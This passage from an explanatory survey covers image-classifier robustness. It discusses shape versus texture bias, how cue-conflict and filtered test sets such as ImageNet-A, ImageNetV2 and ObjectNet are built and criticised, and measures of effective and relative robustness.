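| Both | 74.6 | 69.3 | 66.2 | 69.6 | 57.8 |
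| Both, then ImageNet again | 76.7 | 73.8 | 75.9 | 71.7 | 55.7 |

Training on both sets together improved the score on 13 of the 15 corruptions and slightly worsened it on the other two, zoom blur and brightness. Clean accuracy fell by only 1.5 points. Further training on ImageNet alone restored the clean accuracy but undid more than half of the improvement in mCE.

### Where texture bias comes from

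A texture bias could come from the design of convolutional networks or from their training. Hermann and colleagues tested the design by training AlexNet and ResNet-50 to identify either the shape or the texture in images where the two conflict. One set of images was Navon figures, large letters built from small copies of another letter, which make the two tasks equally hard in principle. Both networks learned the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones. Hermann and colleagues also tested a network that uses attention (the mechanism in transformers) instead of convolution. Its shape bias was 20.2%, close to the 23.2% of a comparable ResNet-50.

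Changes to the training pictures mattered far more. Standard ImageNet training crops each picture at random, sometimes to as little as 8% of its area, and a small crop often shows fur but not the animal's outline. Using central crops instead raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4%. Hermann and colleagues then kept random crops but added ordinary data augmentations one after another.

| Training (each row adds to the one above) | Shape bias (%) | Clean top-1 accuracy (%) |
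|---|---|---|
| Standard random crops | 19.5 | 76.6 |
| Colour distortion | 25.8 | 76.9 |
| Gaussian blur | 30.7 | 76.8 |
| Gaussian noise | 36.1 | 75.9 |
| Crops of at least 64% of the picture | 48.7 | 73.5 |
| Altering more of the pictures | 55.2 | 72.0 |
| Training three times as long | 62.2 | 71.1 |

The final network relies more on shape than on texture, even though it was not trained on any painted pictures. Its accuracy on clean images fell by 5.5 points, but its accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings of the ImageNet classes, rose from 22.4% to 30.5%.

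The training objective had a smaller effect. SimCLR trains a network without labels by making it produce similar outputs for altered copies of the same picture. A ResNet-50 trained this way had a shape bias of 37.0%, compared with 21.9% for one trained with labels in the ordinary way. But a network trained with labels and the same alterations reached 40.4%, so the alterations seem to explain the increase.

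Texture-biased networks also contain more information about shape than their answers suggest. Hermann and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the activations of a frozen AlexNet, and these classifiers identified the shape in cue-conflict images with 77.9% accuracy and the texture with 65.6%. Some of this shape information was lost in the layers that produce the final answer. A network with a low shape bias may therefore still detect shape, even though it usually classifies by texture when the two cues conflict.

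### Whether shape bias causes robustness

Geirhos and colleagues attributed the robustness of their networks trained on Stylized-ImageNet to shape bias. They argued that noise, rain and snow easily disturb surface texture but leave an object's outline fairly stable. This is plausible, but the training both makes texture useless as a cue and exposes the network to a much greater variety of images. That variety might improve robustness whichever cue the network uses.

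The paper's own results already give some reason for doubt. The network trained only on stylised pictures has a shape bias of 81%, but its mCE of 77.3 is slightly worse than the ordinary network's. It resists corruption better, but its extra mistakes on clean pictures cancel the benefit. Its clean errors alone would give an mCE of about 51, so corruption adds about 26 points, compared with about 46 for the ordinary network.

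Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, separated the two explanations more directly. They trained ResNet-18 networks on 20 ImageNet classes, using either stylised pictures or edge maps (black-and-white outlines without texture), then trained both networks further with ordinary photographs mixed in. An ordinary network named the shape on 63 of 400 cue-conflict images, the stylised network on 144 and the edge-map network on 155. Only the stylised network resisted corruptions such as blur considerably better than the ordinary network, whereas the edge-map network should have been at least as robust as the stylised one if shape bias caused robustness.

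They also combined the two methods by applying painting styles to the edge maps, which produced the greatest shape bias. Blending those painted edges with the original photographs, which restores the natural texture, produced the best robustness but a much weaker shape bias. Mummadi and colleagues concluded that stylisation is a strong form of data augmentation and that the shape bias is a by-product. Their networks and set of classes were small, but the result for the blended images is hard to explain if robustness depends on preferring shape.

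Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) found in *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* that adversarial training, which adds adversarial perturbations to the training images, raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 70%. They then compared each adversarially trained network with its ordinary counterpart on images that both classified correctly when clean. On ImageNet-C, adversarial training lowered accuracy from 56.9% to 48.8% for ResNet-50 and from 58.3% to 38.8% for GoogLeNet, but raised it from 35.1% to 44.9% for AlexNet. On silhouettes, which keep only the outline, the adversarially trained ResNet-50 scored 22.3% and the ordinary one 4.0%.

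Together with the results on sketches, this suggests that networks with a stronger shape bias tend to do better when a test removes texture, which is a narrower claim than the original. A high shape bias is a poor predictor of robustness to noise, blur and bad weather, which damage both shape and texture.

### Objections to the cue-conflict test

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) question whether cue-conflict images accurately measure texture bias. One objection is that style transfer carries over colours and small pieces of outline along with the texture, so a network that classifies a boat with a chair texture as a chair may be responding to bits of chair shape.

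They also object that style transfer spreads the texture over the whole picture, including the background, while the shape occupies only part of it. A network that adds up evidence from every position will end up with more evidence for the texture. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) supports this objection with a test where the texture appears only inside the object. Removing it from the background raised the shape bias of ordinary networks about as much as training on stylised pictures did. In a 2018 control experiment, Geirhos and colleagues similarly found a weaker texture bias when they filled silhouettes with texture and left the background white, though they considered those images harder to interpret.

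The remaining objection is that the human figure of 95.9% could be inflated. Participants answered by clicking on one of 16 silhouette icons, which may have prompted them to match shapes. This would not affect the networks' scores.

Burgert and colleagues also argue that the test only shows which cue a network follows when two cues conflict, and the network may follow one just because it is more conspicuous. In ordinary photographs the cues agree, so they consider it more important to know how much the network depends on each. They measured this by weakening one cue at a time and recording how much of its original accuracy a network kept.

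They used 50 photographs from each of 16 categories. To disrupt overall shape, they cut each picture into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces. A 6-by-6 grid also broke up local shape, meaning the outlines of parts such as a wheel or an ear. To reduce texture, they applied a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but mostly preserves edges. Converting the pictures to greyscale removed colour. Twenty people took the same test, choosing from an alphabetical list of words instead of icons, with a "not clear" button for pictures they could not recognise.

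| Share of original accuracy kept (%) | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| MobileNetV3 (a small CNN) | 79.5 | 21.7 | 76.1 | 85.9 |
| Vision transformer | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
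| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The standard ResNet-50 kept about 80% of its accuracy when texture was reduced, but only 28% when shuffling broke up local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks depend mainly on local shape and have no inherent texture bias. The shuffling result is hard to explain if the network uses only very fine texture. In an image 224 pixels wide, each piece of the 6-by-6 grid is about 37 pixels wide, so most windows nine pixels wide stay intact after shuffling, and a network that worked like BagNet-9 should have kept most of its accuracy.

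The same design trained with a modern recipe kept 62%, about as much as a vision transformer. Much of the weakness therefore came from the training rather than from convolution. In further tests, networks trained on medical images depended more on colour, and those trained on aerial and satellite images depended more on texture, which makes sense for classes such as fields and housing.

### Replies and what survives of the original claim

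This comparison is fair only if the bilateral filter removes about as much texture as the 6-by-6 shuffle removes shape. But Burgert and colleagues found that the filter left about half of the texture, according to a score based on fine detail, while the shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape, according to a score based on edges. They acknowledge that no filter removes one cue completely without affecting the others, and that shuffling adds artificial edges between the pieces.

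Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to put the damage on a common scale. They describe each picture by a fixed set of measurements that involve no neural network, and calculate how far apart the 16 categories lie relative to the spread within each one. If this ratio is $J_{\text{clean}}$ for the original pictures and $J_c$ after a change *c*, the damage is

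$$\mathrm{SDI}_c=1-\frac{J_c}{J_{\text{clean}}}.$$

A value of 0 means the categories are as easy to separate as before. Jiang and colleagues reduced texture with Gaussian blur and disrupted shape by smoothly bending the picture, which avoids the artificial edges. At equal levels of damage, all five convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy from the blur than from the bending. By this measure, the networks depend more on texture than on shape after all.

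It isn't clear how much of the reversal comes from the matching, because Jiang and colleagues also changed how they disrupted shape. At the fixed settings they used in a pilot test, before any matching, four of the five networks did worse under blur than under bending. ResNet-50, for example, kept 64% of its accuracy under blur and 72% under bending. Blur also softens the edges that define local shape, so a large drop in accuracy under blur can't be attributed to lost texture alone. Two changes with equal scores on a scale built from hand-designed measurements may not be equally disruptive to a person. Jiang and colleagues limit their conclusion to the changes, models and pictures they tested.

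Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) report further problems with cue-conflict images in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*. When they asked people to identify the texture in these images, the answers agreed only weakly (0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement), compared with 0.73 for the shape. They also point out that shape bias is a ratio, so it doesn't show how well a network recognises either cue. A network that identifies the shape on 8% of images and the texture on 2% has the same shape bias as one that manages 80% and 20%. Shape bias can therefore rise because a network has become worse at recognising textures. This seems to happen when engineers store a network's numbers at lower precision to save memory, since its cue-conflict shape bias rises while its accuracy falls.

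Kim and colleagues also argue that the usual practice of scoring only the 16 categories can credit a network with an answer it would never have given. Under this restricted scoring, convolutional networks identified the shape on an average of 20% of the images and the texture on 30%. When all 1,000 classes were available, they identified the shape on 4% and the texture on 21%. Texture's lead is much larger with all the classes available, so this criticism, if anything, makes the original result look stronger.

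Their replacement test shows shape and texture in separate images and measures how highly the network ranks the correct class for each. ResNet-50 has a texture preference of 0.49 on this test, which is almost evenly balanced, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. But they chose classes whose cues both people and models could recognise, which may have made a balanced result more likely.

The new test also shows no significant effect of adversarial training on the preference for shape. If that is right, Chen and colleagues' adversarially trained networks are weaker evidence about shape bias and robustness, because they may not have become more shape-biased. However, Kim and colleagues expected this result and counted it as a sign that their test works, so it can't also serve as independent evidence. Chen and colleagues also had a separate indication that their networks relied on shape.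 When they cut pictures into pieces and scrambled them, the adversarially trained ResNet-50 scored 34.5% and the ordinary one 58.0%.

Despite these disputes, ordinary ImageNet-trained convolutional networks do usually name the texture in the 2018 images, as both Hermann and colleagues and Chen and colleagues found. The BagNet results don't depend on cue-conflict images, so the disputes don't affect their finding that small local patterns are enough for good accuracy on ImageNet. The size of the texture bias is less certain, because it depends on where the texture appears and how the answers are scored.

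The 2018 images also don't reliably show how much a network depends on texture in ordinary photographs, and the suppression experiments have not settled that question. Geirhos and colleagues attributed texture bias to the training data, and the work on augmentation and modern training supports them. The claim that convolutional networks are texture-biased by nature, which they never made, has the least support.

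### Shape bias in models trained with language

Models that learn from pictures and text together tend to rely on shape more than the networks of 2018. In tests by Burgert and colleagues, CLIP matched people most closely, keeping 75.8% of its accuracy without local shape, compared with 76.3% for people. Burgert and colleagues suggest that matching pictures to captions encourages a model to learn what things are instead of how their surfaces look. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) gives this idea some support, reporting that language guidance during training moved image models towards shape on a small cue-conflict set.

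Models trained without captions can achieve similar results. DeiT, a vision transformer trained this way, kept 73.0% in Burgert and colleagues' local-shape test, nearly as much as CLIP. In the comparison by Jiang and colleagues, a later version of DeiT kept 93.5% of its accuracy under blur and CLIP's vision transformer kept 85.2%, while the two were about equal when the picture was bent. Kim and colleagues tested three models from OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, and three versions of DINOv2, which learns without captions. Their own benchmark showed a significant shape preference in all six, but the original cue-conflict images showed no clear preference in two of the three OpenCLIP models. The choice of test therefore affects the conclusion for recent models as well.

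*Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) found that prompts could shift models that answer questions about pictures towards shape or texture, but could not completely reverse their usual preference. People behave somewhat similarly, since those told to name the texture in the 2018 experiments still had a shape bias of about 70%. Because the prompt can affect such a model's shape-bias score, two scores are comparable only if the prompts were the same.

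## Testing on unmodified photographs with ImageNet-A and related sets

Testers make synthetic shifts, such as ImageNet-C and the cue-conflict images, by modifying existing images. For a natural shift, they collect different photographs and leave them unmodified. This avoids artifacts from filters and style transfer but makes it harder to say exactly what has changed. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, built two such sets, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-O, by searching for photographs on which a particular network fails.

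### How adversarial filtration works

Adversarial filtration means collecting many examples and keeping only those that a chosen model gets wrong. For ImageNet-A, Hendrycks and colleagues first picked 200 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes so that any confusion between them would be a serious mistake, such as confusing a Persian cat with a candle, rather than a minor one, such as confusing a Norwich terrier with a Norfolk terrier. They avoided classes that overlap (such as "bee" and "honeycomb"), classes whose objects have changed a lot since 2012 (such as "iPod") and classes that often appear as the background of a picture (such as "valley").

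They then downloaded photographs that users of iNaturalist, Flickr and other sites had tagged with those classes, and ran two ResNet-50 networks on ten crops of each. They discarded a photograph if either network classified any crop correctly or gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. Some confusions, such as Persian cat with lynx, were very common, so they kept at most 15 examples of each. Graduate students who had memorised the classes then spent several months choosing 7,500 clear photographs that each showed only one of the classes. For dragonflies, the team started with 81,413 photographs, had 8,925 left after the ResNet-50 filter and 1,452 after limiting repeated confusions, and chose 80 by hand.

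Adversarial filtration means searching a large pool for photographs that the network already misclassifies. Unlike an adversarial perturbation, it changes no pixels. The photographs can differ from the training images in pose, lighting, background or any other respect. People can still classify most of them. The ImageNet-A team estimated that graduate students' accuracy on the set was about 90%.

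ImageNet-O tests whether a network becomes less confident when a picture belongs to none of its classes. Hendrycks and colleagues took pictures from the full ImageNet collection, which has about 22,000 classes, and removed the 1,000 classes that networks usually train on. From the rest, they kept 2,000 pictures that a ResNet-50 assigned to one of its own classes with high confidence. One shows a Tyrannosaurus, which looks much like ImageNet's triceratops. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), which measures how well low confidence separates these pictures from ordinary ones. Perfect separation scores 100%, and random guessing scores about 16.7% because one in six test pictures comes from an unknown class.

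### Which networks failed and why

Ordinary classifiers usually have at least 90% accuracy on normal ImageNet photographs of these 200 classes. On ImageNet-A, most of the networks in the table below did far worse. Res2Net is a version of ResNet whose blocks process the image at several scales.

| Network | ImageNet-A accuracy (%) | ImageNet-O AUPR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1.8 | 15.4 |
| DenseNet-121 | 2.2 | 16.1 |
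| ResNet-50, newly trained | 2.2 | 16.2 |
| ResNet-152 | 6.1 | 18.0 |
| ResNeXt-101, larger version | 10.2 | 20.5 |
| Res2Net-50 | 14.6 | 19.5 |
| DeiT-small | 19.1 | 20.9 |
| Res2Net-152 | 22.4 | 23.9 |
| DeiT-base | 28.2 | 24.8 |

The filtering used none of these networks, so the failures transferred from the original ResNet-50s to every type of network tested, including vision transformers. Hendrycks and colleagues contrast this with adversarial perturbations. According to earlier work, most of those transfer only to networks of the same family. They conclude that current networks share weaknesses.

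"Natural Adversarial Examples" describes several recurring kinds of error. Networks overgeneralise, for example by labelling tricycles as bicycles, or thin radiating lines as a harvestman (a long-legged relative of spiders). They also rely too heavily on colour and texture, and they associate backgrounds with classes, such as wood with nails, snow with shovels and hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds. Predictions can also be erratic. In different frames of a swimming alligator, the network predicted a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel. The researchers arrived at these explanations by looking through tens of thousands of candidate pictures and, for some predictions, heat maps of the regions that influenced them. The explanations are plausible, but the researchers did not test them by changing one factor at a time.

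The remedies available at the time helped little. All the rows below use a ResNet-50.

| Change to training | ImageNet-A accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 2.2 |
| Pre-training on photographs of scenes | 1.6 |
| Adversarial training | 1.7 |
| Stylised pictures | 2.3 |
| AugMix (mixes several altered copies of a picture) | 3.8 |
| Cutout (hides part of the picture) | 4.4 |
| Mixup (blends two pictures and their labels) | 6.6 |
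| CutMix (pastes part of one picture into another) | 7.3 |
| Pre-training on 14 million labelled ImageNet pictures | 11.4 |

Training ResNet-50 on stylised pictures as well as ordinary photographs improved its ImageNet-C score but added only 0.13 points on ImageNet-A. A method can therefore work well on synthetic corruptions and do almost nothing for ImageNet-A's unmodified photographs. Even training on 80% of ImageNet-A left accuracy on the other 20% below 2%.

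Changing the architecture helped more. Swapping ResNet-50's blocks for Res2Net's raised accuracy from 2.2% to 14.6%. DeiT, a transformer, scored higher, but it trains with Mixup and other strong augmentation, so the higher score isn't necessarily due to its architecture.

### How the filter affects the scores

Let $f_0$ be the network used as the filter. Leaving aside the manual selection, another network *f* has an accuracy on the filtered set of

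$$\mathbb{P}\big(f(x)=y\mid f_0(x)\neq y\big),$$

which is its accuracy on the photographs that $f_0$ got wrong. For $f_0$ itself, this is zero by construction.

Suppose networks A and B each misclassify 10 of the same 100 photographs, and six of these errors are shared. If a tester filters with A, keeping only the ten photographs it misclassifies, A scores 0% and B scores 40%, because B gets four of them right. Filtering with B would reverse the scores, although the two networks are equally accurate on the original 100. A low score on a filtered set therefore partly reflects how similar a network's errors are to those of the network used as the filter.

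The same effect appears across many networks. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) plots the accuracy of 204 networks on ImageNet-A against their accuracy on ordinary photographs of the same classes. The curve bends sharply at ResNet-50. Networks less accurate than ResNet-50 on ordinary photographs score close to chance (0.5%) on ImageNet-A. For more accurate networks, each additional percentage point on ordinary photographs comes with at least eight on ImageNet-A.

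A simplified case shows why filtering can produce such a bend. Suppose ResNet-50 misclassifies 10% of a pool of photographs. Every weaker network makes all of ResNet-50's mistakes and some more, while every stronger network makes only some of them. All the weaker networks then score 0% on the filtered set. A stronger network with an error of *e* on the pool scores

$$1-\frac{e}{0.10}.$$

If the model has 9% error on the pool, it scores 10% on the filtered set, and if it has 5% error, it scores 50%, so each percentage point of accuracy gained on the pool adds ten points on the filtered set. Real networks' errors don't nest this neatly, but Taori and colleagues measured a similar slope.

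Taori and colleagues found a parallel in Swag, an adversarially filtered test of common-sense reasoning about text. When Swag came out, the best model scored 59% and a human expert scored 85%. Two months later, a language model called BERT scored 86%. They take this as further evidence that filtering can produce tests that are hard only for the models of the time.

The failures on ImageNet-A are still real, because the photographs are unmodified and people can recognise most of them. But the scores don't measure how often a network would fail on unfiltered photographs. In the dragonfly example, the filter discarded 89% of the downloads because a ResNet-50 either classified at least one crop correctly or gave the right class more than 15% confidence. A network that scores 2% on the remaining images could do much better on dragonfly photographs in general.

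### Background, object size and faulty labels

In *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2021) argue that much of ImageNet-A's difficulty comes from the surroundings of the object. They noticed that the objects often take up less of the picture than in ImageNet and that the backgrounds are more cluttered or unusual. For example, most of ImageNet's stingrays are in water, while some of ImageNet-A's are on the shore or in the air. They also made heat maps of the regions behind the network's answers for 100 random ImageNet-A pictures. In about 70% of the pictures it got wrong, these regions did not overlap the object.

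To test the idea, ten volunteers cropped the pictures to the labelled object. ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 0% to 25.2%. Its starting score was zero because of the filter, so almost any change to the pictures could have raised it. But networks that were not used as filters also improved. ResNeXt-101 went from 5.9% to 34.8%, and EfficientNet-B7, a larger convolutional network, went from 38.1% to 49.3%.

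Cropping also enlarges the object, because networks resize their input to a fixed size. When Li and colleagues kept the objects at about their original size, ResNet-50 scored 16.9%. They therefore attribute roughly 17 points of the gain to removing background and the other eight to enlargement.

Automatic cropping also helped. Faster R-CNN, an object detector, proposes boxes that might contain objects and classifies the contents of each. Using it with ResNeXt-101 raised accuracy from 7.4% to 22.3%, with both versions receiving larger images than usual. Unlike the plain classifier, the detector had also been trained on images with boxes drawn around the objects, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of finding the object.

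The volunteers removed 127 faulty pictures, or 1.7% of the set. One labelled "lynx" also contained chairs, which are another ImageNet category, and one labelled "ambulance" contained no ambulance. There were too few faulty pictures to explain the low scores of 2019, but they matter for models that already score near 90%.

Li and colleagues agree that an ideal classifier should cope with unusual backgrounds and small objects, but they object on practical grounds. Many vision systems have a separate component that finds objects, so a tester may want to know how well the classifier recognises an object once that component has located it. For this purpose they made ImageNet-A-Plus, a set of 3,286 closer views. They again removed every image that ResNet-50 could classify, so scores on the new set have the same selection effect.

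On 600 of these pictures, two trained people scored 79.5% and 76.7%. The best network tested, an EfficientNet-B7 trained partly on adversarial perturbations, scored 49.6% on the whole set. Background therefore explains a good part of ImageNet-A's difficulty, but a large gap between people and the network remained without it. The human scores are also well below the 90% estimated for ImageNet-A, even though both people had first scored at least 90% on ordinary ImageNet pictures of the same classes.

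### ImageNetV2 and the effect of collecting photographs again

A model's accuracy can drop on a new test set even if nobody tried to make the set difficult. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) repeated ImageNet's collection procedure as closely as they could. They searched Flickr for photographs uploaded around the same time as the originals. Paid workers then selected the ones that showed a given class from grids of 48 candidates. The resulting set, ImageNetV2, has 10,000 photographs, ten for each class.

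Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points for most networks. AlexNet dropped from 56.5% to 44.0% and ResNet-152 from 78.3% to 67.0%. To explain this, Recht and colleagues split the difference in error between the original test set *S* and the new one *S′* into three parts:

$$L_S-L_{S'}=(L_S-L_D)+(L_D-L_{D'})+(L_{D'}-L_{S'}).$$

Here *L* is a network's error, and *D* and *D′* are the distributions that the two sets come from. The term $L_S-L_D$ reflects years of choosing networks by their results on the same test set, which could make them look better than they are. The term $L_D-L_{D'}$ is the effect of real differences between the two kinds of photographs. The last term is sampling error, only about one point either way for a set of this size.

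If repeated use of the old test set were the main cause, later networks should have gained less on the new photographs than on the old ones. Instead, the results closely followed the line

$$\text{new accuracy}=1.11\times\text{original accuracy}-20.2,$$

with accuracies in percent. Going from 70% to 80% on the original set corresponds to going from 57.5% to 68.6% on the new one, so later networks lost slightly less. The ranking of the networks also hardly changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder, though they could not rule out that reusing the test set had inflated every network's score by about the same amount.

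They then showed how much depends on which photographs a tester keeps. An image's selection frequency is the share of workers who select it as an example of its class. For the original ImageNet validation set, the average is 0.71. The team built three test sets from the same candidates:

| Way of choosing photographs | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
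| Match the original set's frequencies in each class | 0.73 | −11.8 |
| Choose from those with at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 |
| Take the ten highest in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 |

All three sets contain correctly labelled photographs from the same website, yet average accuracy varies by about 14 points between them. The large drop occurred on the version matched to the original, which makes it look as though networks fail on photographs just as clear as the original ones.

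Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) dispute this reading in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*. A selection frequency based on about ten workers is noisy, so a photograph's high score may be partly luck and will tend to fall with a new group of workers. Matching on noisy frequencies can therefore leave the new set less clear than the old one even when the measured averages agree. After remeasuring the frequencies and correcting for this bias, Engstrom and colleagues estimated that only 3.6 ± 1.5 points of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

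This correction suggests that most of the accuracy drop on ImageNetV2 comes from photographs that workers found less typical or less clear, not from networks failing to extrapolate to equivalent ones. But these photographs are not necessarily too hard to recognise, since Taori and colleagues cite an experiment in which people did about as well on ImageNetV2 as on the original set.

### ObjectNet and controlled photographs

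In *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) decided in advance what should vary. They asked people to photograph household objects in their own homes, and randomly assigned each photograph one of four rooms, one of three camera angles and one of 50 object rotations. An animated box on the phone's screen showed how to hold or place the object. The instructions named the object but almost never showed a picture of one, to avoid steering people towards a particular kind of chair or teapot.

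Barbu and colleagues kept 50,000 of 95,824 photographs taken by nearly 6,000 people. Unlike ImageNet-A's creators, they did not use a classifier to choose which photographs to keep. The set covers 313 classes, 113 of them shared with ImageNet. Six networks from AlexNet onwards scored 40 to 45 points lower on the shared classes than on ordinary ImageNet photographs, and ResNet-152 scored 29%.

ResNet-152's accuracy differed between the best and worst settings by about 15 points for background, 20 for rotation and 15 for viewpoint. Barbu and colleagues report that keeping only the better settings restores most of the lost accuracy. These figures probably overstate the effects, because the team ranked the settings separately within each class before averaging. With 160 photographs per class, each of the four rooms has only about 40. If a class had a true accuracy of 30% in every room, the measured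 accuracy in its best and worst rooms would still differ by about 15 points by chance alone.

Other evidence suggests that ObjectNet is difficult for reasons beyond its unfamiliar style of photograph. When Barbu and colleagues retrained ResNet-152's last layer on eight ObjectNet images per shared class, accuracy rose by ten points, to 39%. Earlier research had found an average gain of about 37 points from the same number of images on 11 other datasets. With 64 images per class, ResNet-152 reached only 50% on ObjectNet.

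Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, objected that many of the photographs show several objects but classifiers must give a single label. A network that correctly names the table under a teapot gets no credit. Using his code, accuracy rose by 20 to 30% when he applied the classifiers to the labelled object alone. Compared with the results published by Barbu and colleagues, he recovered about 10 to 15% of the performance loss. He still found that networks do far worse on ObjectNet than on ImageNet.

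Seven people reached about 95% accuracy on ObjectNet, but they were saying which objects were present in the scene. This is easier than guessing which one object the label refers to, so the gap between 95% and a network's score partly reflects the difference in tasks.

### Scores of recent models

Scores on ImageNet-A rose quickly. Li and colleagues cite a 2020 result of 83.7% for a very large network trained on a huge collection of extra images. In the 2025 comparison of frozen models that also gave the recent ImageNet-C scores, DINOv3 reached about 87% on ImageNet-A and 79% on ObjectNet. PEcore, from Meta's Perception Encoder project, reached about 89% and 80%.

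These models can recognise most of the photographs that ResNet-50 misclassified. But ImageNet-A contains that 2015 network's mistakes, so a high score doesn't show that a recent model has few weaknesses of its own. DINOv3 would score near zero on a set filtered to keep the photographs it misclassifies, just as ResNet-50 did on ImageNet-A. Scores near 90% are also close to the estimated human accuracy, and nearly 2% of the pictures are faulty, so a difference of a point or two between top models means little.

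The rise on ObjectNet is better evidence of broad improvement because no network's errors determined which photographs went into the set. The increase from 29% to about 80% suggests that models now recognize objects much better at odd angles and in unusual rooms. It doesn't show why, since the newer models differ from ResNet-152 in size, design and training data. Both test sets have been public since 2019, and web-scale training data may have included some of the same photographs or very similar ones.

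### Choosing filtered, re-collected or controlled photographs

Filtered photographs are most useful for finding a model's mistakes and checking whether a later version has fixed them. The tester should filter with the current model, since an older one mostly finds mistakes that newer models no longer make. Rankings on the resulting set should exclude the filter model, and models similar to it will also be at a disadvantage. Recording how many photographs enter and leave each stage also helps, because a score on the final set can't be converted to a failure rate without those counts.

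To check whether a reported accuracy holds for new photographs of the same kind, a tester should repeat the original collection procedure. The dispute over ImageNetV2 suggests that the tester should then use a new group of people to measure the clarity of both the original and new photographs. Otherwise, the tester may mistake a difference in how the photographs were selected for a failure of the model.

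Controlled photographs are the best way to find out which conditions cause a failure, such as whether a household robot will recognise a mug lying on its side, but they take more work. At the reported average of 1.5 minutes per photograph and $10 an hour, ObjectNet's 95,824 photographs would have cost about $24,000 in wages, and nearly half were then discarded. The method works only for things that people can safely move, which excludes most animals, vehicles and buildings. A tester with a smaller budget can vary fewer conditions and take more photographs of each, which also makes differences between conditions easier to distinguish from chance.

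## Separating robustness from ordinary accuracy

High accuracy under any other shift, like a low mCE, may only show that a network makes few mistakes in general. Taori and colleagues illustrate the problem with two networks. One scores 80% on the ordinary test set and 75% on the shifted one, and the other scores 90% and 76%. The second gets more shifted images right, but they call the first more robust because it loses only five points to the shift, while the second loses 14.

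The size of the drop in accuracy can also mislead, because a network that guesses at random loses no accuracy under any shift. A tester therefore needs to check whether a network keeps more accuracy under a shift than is normal for networks that perform similarly on unshifted data.

### Effective and relative robustness

Effective robustness is a network's accuracy under a shift minus the accuracy that its clean accuracy predicts. If $\mathrm{acc}_1(f)$ is the clean accuracy of network *f* and $\mathrm{acc}_2(f)$ is its accuracy under the shift, then

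$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)\big).$$

The baseline β(*x*) is the accuracy we would expect an ordinary network with clean accuracy *x* to have under the shift. Suppose, for illustration, that β(80%) = 68% and β(90%) = 80%.

| | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under the shift (%) | Baseline (%) | Effective robustness (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First network | 80 | 75 | 68 | +7 |
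| Second network | 90 | 76 | 80 | −4 |

To find the baseline, Taori and colleagues measure many networks that had no special training for robustness on both test sets, and fit a line to the results. They don't fit it to the raw percentages. Accuracy can't fall below 0% or rise above 100%, but a straight line can. The line that Recht and colleagues fitted to raw accuracies on ImageNetV2, for example, would give −9% for a network with a clean accuracy of 10%. Taori and colleagues first convert each accuracy with the logit function, which is the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones and has no upper or lower limit:

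$$\mathrm{logit}(x)=\ln\frac{x}{1-x},\qquad \beta(x)=\mathrm{logit}^{-1}\big(w\,\mathrm{logit}(x)+b\big).$$

Linear regression on the converted accuracies gives *w* and *b*. The two illustrative baseline values correspond to *w* = 0.78 and *b* = −0.33, which give about 88% for a clean accuracy of 95%. The expected drop is therefore 12 points for a network with 80% clean accuracy, 10 points at 90% and 7 points at 95%.

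A change to training can raise effective robustness while making the network worse. Suppose an engineer retrains the second network in the table and ends up with the first. Effective robustness rises from −4 to +7, but accuracy under the shift falls from 76% to 75%. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, which compares the changed network *f′* with the original *f*:

$$\tau(f')=\mathrm{acc}_2(f')-\mathrm{acc}_2(f).$$

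Here it is −1 point. A useful method should have positive values on both measures.

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) points out that a model can beat the baseline even more simply, by mixing in random answers. For example, a 1,000-class network on the illustrative baseline might have 90% accuracy on the original test set and 80% on the shifted one. If random labels replace one in nine of its answers, the accuracies fall to about 80% and 71%. The change has only added mistakes, but the network's effective robustness has risen from 0 to +3 percentage points.

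Real networks showed a similar pattern. In one test, Taori and colleagues grouped video frames that look alike to people and scored each network on its worst frame in each group. Adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but the ResNet-50s among them averaged −8.5 points in relative robustness, meaning they got fewer frames right on average than the baseline networks without adversarial training.

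### The comparison of 204 networks

In 2020, Taori and colleagues applied these measures to 204 ImageNet networks in 213 test conditions, the largest such comparison at the time. The networks included 78 standard ones, which set the baseline, and 86 with a training method or design meant to improve robustness. The natural shifts included ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and sets of video frames. The synthetic shifts were stylised pictures, adversarial perturbations and 38 corruptions.

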